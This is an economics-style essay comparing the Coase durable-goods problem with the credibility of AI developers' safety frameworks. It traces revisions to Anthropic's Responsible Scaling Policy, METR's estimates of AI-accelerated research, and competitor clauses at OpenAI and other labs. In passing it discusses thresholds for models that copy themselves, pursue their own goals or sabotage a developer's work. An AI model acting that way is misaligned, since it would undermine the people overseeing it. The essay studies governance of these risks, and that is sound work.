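A seller that can revise its price every week has more freedom than one that can revise it once a year, yet earns about a fifth as much. Its customers are no more patient, but they don't have to wait as long for the next cut, so they are less likely to believe the current price will last.

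The number of remaining revisions also matters. At δ = 0.99, Rawat finds that a seller with only two selling periods earns 99 percent of the commitment profit, because buyers who wait face a final price the seller can't cut later. That share falls to 92 percent with 10 periods, 63 percent with 50, and 23 percent with 200. A believable last revision would therefore solve much of the problem, but a seller that announces one has to convince people it won't announce another.

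Frequent revision can even cancel the advantage a seller gains from having many goods. In Whitmeyer's *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026), each buyer places either a high or a low value on each good. The seller can predict what a buyer will pay for the whole collection much better than for a single good, so it can sell everything together and collect nearly the full value, even without the power to commit. But if it can revise its offers often enough relative to the number of goods, its revenue per good falls back to the lower of the two values.

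### Proofs and a test

McAfee and Wiseman set out conditions under which the conjecture holds mathematically. If even the least keen buyer values the good at more than it costs to make, there is generally only one equilibrium. As price changes become more frequent, the opening price approaches that buyer's value, which may still be well above cost. In the worked example, that value and the cost are both zero, so the low-price outcome is only one of several equilibria. The derivation arrived at it by assuming that buyers respond only to the current price and ignore the seller's past behavior.

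Real sellers seem to do much better than the conjecture implies. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose's test of the theory on e-books, which should suit it well because they last forever, cost little to supply, are hard to resell, and have prices that sellers can change quickly. Tabarrok and Groseclose estimated cost from the prices of out-of-copyright e-books. The prices of other e-books started well above that level and didn't fall steadily, and the books kept selling over many periods.

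The two economists disagree about the reason. Tabarrok thinks commitment isn't that hard, since firms make commitments to workers, customers and contractors all the time. Groseclose thinks that buyers' other options explain the result. Either way, a developer's ability to revise its framework doesn't by itself make the framework worthless. If it did, many patents and copyrights would be worthless by the same logic, and they plainly aren't.

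### From prices to safety standards

Coase's argument is about prices, so applying it to safety frameworks is an analogy. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Durable good | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Seller | Developer |
| Price | Strictness of the standard |
| Next price | Next version of the framework |
| Time between possible price changes | Time between possible revisions |
| Buyers who wait for a lower price | Rivals, regulators and staff who act on the standard they expect later |
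| Profit the seller loses because buyers wait | Trust the developer never gains |

If others expect a developer to relax its safety standard next year, rivals have little reason to hold back their own models this year, legislators have a reason to write a law now, and engineers choosing an employer will give the current standard less weight. The developer then gains little by publishing a strict standard, so it might as well publish a weaker one.

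The analogy fits developers' freedom to revise their safety policies quite well. Anthropic has often revised its policy, needing only its own board's approval, and many of the revisions may have been harmless. But buyers in the durable-goods model respond to the seller's power to cut the price later. Similarly, a developer that could revise its policy next week has a credibility problem even if it doesn't change the policy for a year.

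People can also guess the direction of the pressure on prices and safety standards. Buyers know that the next price will be lower because the customers willing to pay the most have already bought. Those who rely on a safety framework know that a pause becomes more expensive as models become more valuable. They can be less sure of the outcome than buyers, because safeguards may get cheaper and a developer may tighten its rules after an alarming test result. If a standard were as likely to rise as to fall, expecting a revision would do much less damage to trust.

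The durable-goods mechanism doesn't carry over to safety standards. A durable-goods seller wants to cut its price because its best customers have bought and left the market, but publishing a standard doesn't use up anyone's demand. A developer is tempted to weaken its standard as models become more capable and rivals get stronger. That temptation can grow with time, whereas the durable-goods seller has a smaller market left after every sale. The formula with s therefore can't predict how far a developer's standards will fall.

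People who expect a weaker safety standard don't all wait for it, as buyers do when they expect a price cut. A legislator who expects one ought to hurry. Both the buyer and the legislator look past the current terms to the later ones. Frequent revision still matters to such people, but for a simpler reason than in Coase's argument. The sooner each version is replaced, the less useful it is as a guide for long-term decisions. An engineer who plans to stay for four years would spend half that time under a policy that lasts two years, but only an eighth of it under one that lasts six months.

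Failing to commit has almost opposite effects on welfare in the two cases. In the worked example, buyers and the seller together gain 0.375 if the price stays at 0.5, and 0.5 if it falls to zero, because everyone then gets the good, so the seller's inability to commit is good for society. When a developer lowers a safety standard, the people who bear the extra risk may have no dealings with the developer. A device that keeps prices high harms buyers, but a similar device in a safety framework could protect the public.

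In Coase's story, a seller of e-books learns nothing between one price and the next, so being able to change the price doesn't help it. AI developers do learn between revisions, so a safety framework that nobody could change would be more credible but wrong in some places.

Coase assumed one seller and many buyers, each too small to affect the price, whereas frontier developers have rivals. Ausubel and Deneckere (1987), in *One is Almost Enough for Monopoly*, proved that several sellers without commitment power may jointly earn almost as much as a monopolist with perfect commitment. Even the threat that a new seller might enter can let a monopolist act as if it could commit. These results show that we can't assume a developer with rivals is less credible than one without. But they only describe what can happen in equilibrium, and they don't establish that AI companies will hold each other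 to high standards.

Some members of a developer's audience are also powerful enough to affect its decisions individually. *The Effect of a Finite Time Horizon in the Durable Good Monopoly* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2018) discusses an earlier result about a market with a limited number of buyers whose values everyone knows. If there is no final period, the seller can charge each buyer their full value, starting with the buyer who values the good most, by refusing to lower the price until that buyer has bought. Buyers then gain nothing by waiting. A developer's next move may similarly depend on what one powerful legislature does, while a seller's can't depend on a single shopper among millions.

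### What the escapes would look like in a safety framework

Economists have found several ways for a durable-goods seller to keep its price up, but some would work much better than others for a developer.

Renting is the oldest solution to the durable-goods problem. A monopolist earns more by renting out a durable good than by selling it, as the Experimental Economics Center (2006) explains in its teaching materials. Renters return the good, so every customer is in the market again next period. A lower rent would therefore also apply to the customers willing to pay the most, and the monopolist no longer gains by cutting it.

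The counterpart for a safety framework would be trust granted for a limited time. A legislature could delay a law for one year and renew the delay only if the developer had kept its standard. The developer in the pause example received all 10 before its promise fell due, so it had nothing more to gain by keeping it. If it had received the 10 in yearly installments, it would have lost the remaining installments by breaking the promise. This approach works better for laws and customer contracts than for staff, who can resign but can't take back the research they have already done.

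A seller can also protect early buyers against its own later price cuts. In *Coase and Christmas*, Tabarrok (2003) mentions shops that promise to match their own lower price for 30 days. Suppose the seller in the worked example charges 0.5, sells to half the buyers, and owes them all a refund of the difference if the price ever falls. Cutting the price to p brings in 0.5 − p new buyers, who pay p(0.5 − p) in total. The refunds cost 0.5(0.5 − p). Since p is below 0.5, the refunds always exceed the new revenue, so the seller never cuts the price.

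A developer could owe something similar to people who relied on a stricter standard. Staff who joined under it might be allowed to leave with their unvested shares, and customers might be allowed to end their contracts without penalty. In the pause example, breaking the promise cost 2 and keeping it cost 6, so these obligations would have to cost the developer more than 4 to change its decision. They would also need to be in force when dangerous models arrive. Otherwise the developer could wait for them to expire and then weaken its standard, just as a shop with a 30-day price guarantee can cut its price on day 31.

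Limited capacity works by slowing the seller down. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn 1986) showed that a seller without commitment sells more slowly if producing faster costs more per unit, so Coase's full result needs constant costs. McAfee and Wiseman studied a seller that must pay for the capacity to sell quickly and can buy more at any time. In their case, where the least keen buyer's value is only slightly above cost, even a tiny price for capacity lets the seller earn at least 29.8 percent of the full monopoly profit. Once few buyers remain, extra capacity isn't worth buying. Buyers anticipate this from the start, so they expect prices to fall slowly and have less reason to wait.

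For a developer, the equivalent would be a slow and expensive procedure for weakening its framework, such as several months of outside review for each change. Slowness is credible for a seller because it gains less from speeding up as it runs out of buyers, but a developer may gain more from a quick revision as its models improve. If the developer controls the procedure, it may benefit from shortening it just when delay matters most.

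Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, consider contracts that can set terms over several periods. Each period, the seller either keeps the existing contract or replaces it. Such a contract can still work as a commitment even though the seller can replace it. In their model, where each buyer values the good at one of two levels, the seller's profit stays above the lower value by some fixed margin, however patient everyone is.

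A developer could write parts of its framework into the software that controls its models. The software might, for example, close access to a model on a set date unless the required test results had arrived. The developer could still rewrite the software, but it would have to do so deliberately, and its engineers would see the change. This would cover only some promises, because code can check a date or a test score much more easily than it can judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

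Buyers' outside options, which Groseclose favors as the explanation for e-book prices, help the seller keep its price up in a less obvious way. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) showed that if buyers can leave for something else, the seller charges the monopoly price in every period. Suppose the lowest value among the remaining buyers is 0.3, and each of them could gain 0.1 elsewhere. The seller never needs to charge less than 0.2, because at that price every buyer does at least as well by buying as by leaving. The buyer with a value of 0.3 can therefore gain at most 0.1 by waiting, and would do better to take the 0.1 elsewhere now. The same reasoning then applies to the next-lowest buyer, and so on, until nobody waits and the seller has no reason to cut its price.

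The best match in AI is a customer who finds a developer's safeguards too strict. If such customers leave for another developer for good, loosening the safeguards later won't win them back, so the developer has less reason to do it. Customers who would return as soon as the rules relax give it more reason. Most businesses can switch back, so this escape looks weak for developers. It is also somewhat fragile in theory. Jack Fanning's *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) adds a very small chance that either side will always insist on some fixed price. The seller then has to charge less than the buyer's lowest possible outside option or half the buyer's lowest possible value, whichever is higher.

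Developers already depend on reputation to escape the durable-goods problem. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that as price changes become more frequent, a seller can earn anything from zero to the full monopoly profit. Their result covers cases like the worked example, where the least keen buyer's value equals the cost. Buyers expect the seller to follow a profitable path of prices, and if it ever departs from that path, they expect the low prices of Coase's outcome from then on. This threat deters the seller from departing. Frequent revision therefore destroys a seller's credibility if buyers ignore its past, but it need not do so if they watch for the first lapse and react immediately.

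The seller needs to have future sales it could lose. If it charged 0.5 forever, the top half of the market would buy at once and nobody else would buy at that price, so the seller would lose nothing by cutting it. The price therefore has to fall over time to leave some sales for later, but slowly enough that early buyers don't wait. Similarly, a developer's reputation holds it to its standards only while people still have trust to give or withdraw.

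*Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2026) finds a similar effect among companies that sell consumer data. When a seller can offer only one package at a time and both sides are patient enough, the seller's reputation is a shared expectation about its future offers, which collapses the first time the seller departs from it. Sellers with identical costs and customers can have very different outcomes because their customers expect different offers. If AI developers are similar, two companies with the same finances and written policy could deserve quite different amounts of trust, and studying their incentives alone would not reveal which deserved more.

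## Telling a justified revision from a retreat

A reputation that collapses at the first lapse protects the public only if people can recognize a lapse. Buyers can easily see that a price has fallen, but it is harder to tell whether a developer that loosens its safety framework is escaping a promise that has become burdensome or correcting a rule that was wrong from the start. The developer will probably describe either one as learning from experience.

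Some rules turn out to be wrong. In September 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a reason for stronger safeguards. It chose this threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). By October 2024 the company had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require those safeguards, so it made the threshold a trigger for more testing instead. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Without these changes, the policy would have remained too strict about self-copying and would not have covered accelerated AI research.

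### Rules with an exit

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) examines how hard it should be to override a rule. In the model, a government puts monetary policy in the hands of a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker decides alone. In an extreme slump the benefit would be larger, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from overruling. The best penalty is above zero, because without one there would be no commitment, but it is finite, so that policy can still respond to a disaster.

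In the pause example, the developer loses 6 by pausing and 2 by breaking its promise. Suppose it values the harm a pause prevents at 5 if the danger is real and at 0 if the threshold is badly drawn. Its net loss from pausing is then 1 when the danger is real and 6 when it isn't. With a penalty of 2, it pauses in the first case and overrides the rule in the second, which is what a sensible public would want. A penalty of 7 would secure the pause when the danger is real, but would also make the developer pause when it isn't.

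Any penalty between 1 and 6 separates good overrides from bad ones here, but only because the developer cares about the harm. If it didn't, it would lose 6 by pausing in either case, and no penalty could separate the two. The right range also changes with the loss from pausing. If that loss rises to 18 while the developer still values the harm at 5, the net losses are 13 and 18, and a penalty of 2 no longer prevents any overrides.

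The public in Lohmann's model can see a slump, but often only the developer knows whether its threshold was badly set, and it has a reason to claim it was even when it wasn't. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, using the example of a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend.

In a small version of their model, a saver has one unit of money, and θ measures how urgently they will need to spend some of it now. Beforehand, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. A calm saver values spending c at θ log c + log(1 − c), so they would save 1/(1 + θ), which falls from half the money to a third as θ rises. On the day, the saver counts the second term at only a fraction β of its value and saves β/(θ + β), which is too little whenever β is below 1.

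A rule that allowed less saving in an emergency would fail, because only the saver knows θ and would always report an emergency. The best rule in this example requires the saver to save at least m and lets them choose freely above that.

1. Let θ* be the urgency at which the saver would choose exactly m unprompted, so m = β/(θ* + β). The minimum binds everyone with a more urgent need.
2. The minimum should be right on average for those it binds. Their average urgency is (θ* + 2)/2, so m = 1/(1 + (θ* + 2)/2).
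3. Setting the two equal gives θ* = 2β/(2 − β).

| Weight on the future (β) | Minimum saving | Share of savers who still choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no temptation) | 33.3% | All |
| 0.9 | 35.5% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 33% |
| 2/3 or lower | 40% | None |

A saver facing stronger temptation should have less discretion, and none at β = 2/3. Greater uncertainty justifies more discretion. If θ could be anywhere from 1 to 4, a third of savers would choose freely even at β = 2/3, and the minimum would fall to 25 percent.

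Fast progress in AI worsens both problems by making a pause more tempting to skip and widening the range of situations that a rule written today has to fit. So the model doesn't settle how strict a safety framework should be, but it does suggest setting a floor that the developer can't go below and leaving it free to choose above that. Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons "equally or more robust" sets such a floor, but few of its other promises do.

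### Two clocks

METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, based largely on software tasks. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) in n months, which is about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in a year.

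Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months and an outside check on its procedures about once a year. Between two yearly checks, models go from handling three-hour tasks to handling thirty-hour tasks. The company may well have chosen its safeguards with the weaker model in mind, although a tenfold increase in task length doesn't make the newer model ten times as dangerous.

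Rules that name a fixed ability go out of date fastest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company conclude that a model had not reached its thresholds for automated research by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace. By November 2026, METR had measured public models at up to 27 hours.

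One would expect a policy to lag behind all this, and for its first year Anthropic's did.

| Version | In effect from | Days since the last version | Among the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Longer testing interval; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | That threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More insiders left out of the security standard |
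| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Automated-research threshold redefined |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Automated-research threshold redefined again |

After the February 2026 rewrite, a new version of Anthropic's policy appeared every 34 days on average, while the length of task a model could handle doubled about every 110 days, so the policy changed about three times per doubling. In November Anthropic was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A company that revises this often can keep its rules current, but people who rely on those rules need some way to judge each change.

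### What Anthropic changed before 2026

The October 2024 revision doubled the time that improvements made after a model's main training could accumulate before Anthropic had to test it fully again, from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to keep running tests when they could have been making the tests better. It also admitted that its latest round had finished three days late. Relaxing a deadline right after missing it looks bad, but three days is a trivial lapse, and Anthropic disclosed it unprompted along with several others. Some of its tests, for instance, had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy also kept a second trigger that didn't depend on the calendar, since a fourfold rise in effective computing power still required a full test. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well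 as more hardware.)

Anthropic also dropped a more serious commitment, which was to write each standard before it was needed. In 2023 it sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that this covered both the capability thresholds for the next level and the tests that would warn of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, the policy contained the thresholds but not the warning tests, and it did not yet specify most of the ASL-4 safeguards.

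This promise addressed time inconsistency by requiring Anthropic to write the next rule while it was still easy to follow. Anthropic says it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That is a fair reason to abandon the levels, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't define its next tests early, however it grouped them.

The change was also easy to miss. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment, but the summary of version 2.1 on its website includes only the new promise that replaced it, to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. If embarrassment is the main deterrent to overriding a rule, as it was in the pause example, then a quiet revision makes a commitment easier to abandon.

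The last change before the rewrite concerned insiders, meaning people within the company who might steal a model's weights. The only insiders the ASL-3 security standard had not covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", who secretly work for a government and are especially hard to stop. From 14 May 2025, it no longer covered any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard, on 22 May.

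### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It introduced this one in October 2024 because such models could create new dangers faster than the company could test for them.

Version 2.1 split the AI R&D threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to meet the ASL-3 security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, described a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" and required at least ASL-4 security, which should stop even a hostile state from stealing the weights.

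The February 2026 rewrite removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic had reported trouble showing that a model had not crossed it. A new category for models that could sabotage the company's work served part of the same purpose, and Anthropic promised to report the risks from those models. But the remaining threshold was much more abstract than an entry-level researcher, whom an outsider can picture. To meet it under version 3.0, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

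Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model later estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. At the time, METR thought progress had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) based the threshold on the pace of progress. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if it observed or expected progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The doubling would have to be plausibly due to automation, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".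 Anthropic said on its website that this didn't significantly change the substance, but its changelog refers to "some substantive changes". One was the baseline for measuring progress, which changed from a historical period in version 3.0 to a hypothetical present in which AI does little of the research.

Version 3.4 requires progress to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI assistants kept it steady. Progress would then be double what it would have been without AI, which is enough to pass the test in version 3.1, but it would be no faster than before, so it would fail the tests in versions 3.0 and 3.4. Anthropic gave almost exactly this case as its reason for the change. It wants the threshold to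 mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and steady progress doesn't suggest that this has begun.

Version 3.4 also replaced "could lead" with "seems likely to lead". Both edits make the threshold harder to cross.

### METR's assessment

METR had already questioned how Anthropic judged this threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

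Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applied the July wording. As Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the report stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The August statement was therefore true by 0.03, but nobody can measure the speedup to within a tenth.

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff for its own assessment, published on 5 November. Zvi quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9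 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. It saw no bottleneck likely to halt progress within a year, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

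The redactions also shaped the argument that followed. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic had left unredacted. If he is right, Ord's objection weakens only the published evidence, and the public has to trust METR about the rest.

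Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold, but METR's central figures leave room for doubt. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On one reading, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Progress without AI would then have run at 1.2 times the old pace, and 2 is only about 1.7 times 1.2. Anthropic would therefore have doubled its historical rate but not the rate it would have had without AI, and version 3.4 requires both. The other route to the threshold, replacing all the researchers, was further off. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that by August Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

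Anthropic resolved the question five days after METR's assessment, when it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the expectation was enough. UA.News reported this as a threshold the company might reach soon, since Anthropic hadn't found any current model to be over it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had sometimes been slow to notice significant acceleration and might be again. This admission carries more weight than one in a blog post because false statements to investors can carry legal penalties.

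### Judging two of the revisions

Outsiders rarely know why a developer changed a rule, but they can ask four things about the change:

1. Does it make the rule easier for the developer to satisfy?
2. Did it come just before a model or a report to which the old rule would have applied?
3. Had the developer said in advance what would justify such a change?
4. Would the people who relied on the promise have accepted the reason if they had heard it when the developer made the promise?

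The last question matters most because it separates new information from time inconsistency. An engineer joining in 2023 would probably have accepted a promise to keep a safeguard unless the ability was found to be harmless, but would have thought much less of a promise to keep it unless it became expensive.

The other questions can mislead on their own. In May 2026, for example, the novel-weapons threshold became broader in one respect and narrower in another. Version 3.1 covered weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and the new wording also covers comparable ones. But to meet the threshold, a model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to help significantly. Timing becomes a weaker clue as revisions become more frequent, because when a company issues a new version every month, almost every version will come shortly before something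 important. A developer may also revise a standard just before applying it because that is when it reads the standard most carefully.

The May 2025 change to the insider rule does badly on the first three questions. It loosened the standard eight days before Anthropic launched the first model that had to meet it. Anthropic had specified in advance who approves a change but not what would justify one. It had also promised to reconsider its capability thresholds when it upgraded its safeguards, but that promise didn't cover changes to the safeguards themselves, such as this one.

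Anthropic gave a substantive reason. The biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that this is more likely to happen through someone bypassing the filters than through someone stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. It added that its main concern about automated research was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally doesn't require theft.

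This is a respectable argument, and someone joining the company in October 2024 might have accepted it. But it doesn't depend on anything discovered since then, so it could have gone into the October 2024 version. It also has a gap, because a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. People who had relied on the older text could fairly call the change a retreat, though a small one, since the standard had never covered the most dangerous insiders.

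The July 2026 change to the automated-research threshold looks equally suspicious at first. Anthropic raised the threshold a month before the risk report that found it unmet, and in the same month finished training a powerful internal model, codenamed Model 2. No rule set in advance governed the change either. Anthropic has such a rule for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't reach it, but that rule doesn't cover the thresholds.

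The reason is much more defensible, though. Someone who read "dramatic acceleration" in March 2025, or "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in February 2026, would not have expected steady progress to count. Adding a historical baseline mostly fixed a gap that version 3.1 had created three months earlier. Replacing "could" with "seems likely to" is harder to defend, because a warning threshold is more useful if it is crossed while the danger is only possible. Even so, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later under the stricter wording, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rewrote the threshold to avoid crossing it.

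By then, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to much less. Under version 2.2, the higher threshold for automated research required security that could keep out a hostile state. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that level for the whole industry, but Anthropic itself promises only measures such as completing ambitious security projects, closely monitoring its internal AI development and submitting its risk reports to outside review. The change came with version 3.0, which also ended the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The lighter requirements reduce the pressure Karnofsky described to play down a model's abilities, so Anthropic can be more candid about crossing a threshold that no longer obliges it to stop.

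## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since February 2026, Anthropic's promises about pausing have depended mostly on what other developers do. A provision that ties a developer's standard to its rivals' behavior is called a competitor clause.

The pause example shows the appeal of such a clause. The developer loses 6 by pausing and 2 by breaking its promise. Suppose it values the harm that its pause would prevent at 5 if its rivals also pause, but at only 1 if they don't. Its net loss from pausing is then 1 if they pause and 5 if they don't, so it would keep an unconditional promise only if they paused. People who knew the figures would expect this. If it promised to pause only when its rivals did, it would always keep its word. It wouldn't pause any more often, but the public would know when to expect a pause.

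That assumes everyone can see what the rivals are doing. In practice the developer usually has to guess, so it matters a lot what the promise requires of it while it doesn't know.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, trace what happened to that commitment.

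Anthropic's 2023 promise already had an exception. The company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it made the exception much broader. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

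Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would have similar results if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, strict safeguards are optional under the new policy, whereas the old one kept them in force. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

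Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which rivals' behavior creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to establish | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
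| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

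"Highly capable" here means a model past the threshold for automated research. Neither promise to delay applies to a model below that threshold, even one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The two promises also leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless rival all reach the threshold at about the same time. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead. The second doesn't apply either, because it applies only if all such competitors are careful. One careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and this is surely the case that people worried about an AI race have in mind.

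In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances. In the current version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A doesn't require it. The training delay it announced in November is consistent with this, but Anthropic could keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing.

If the absolute risk from the industry is high, Anthropic must meet extra requirements to justify going ahead because of what rivals are doing, an argument based on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what rivals' models already cause. Its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust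 must approve the report. Having to leave such an embarrassing record could discourage casual use of the argument.

### The clause at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability, but only if it meets these conditions:

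1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the trigger more briefly as the release of "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. But when OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework OpenAI was applying.

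As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's Appendix A. If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, it has to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic in the same position has no duty to add any. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as rigorous confirmation.

Similar language is common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, directly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models cause. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, they were these four:

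| Developer | Version | Wording in force in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Some safeguards would reduce society's risk "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold if the feared outcome "would not occur without this particular model" |
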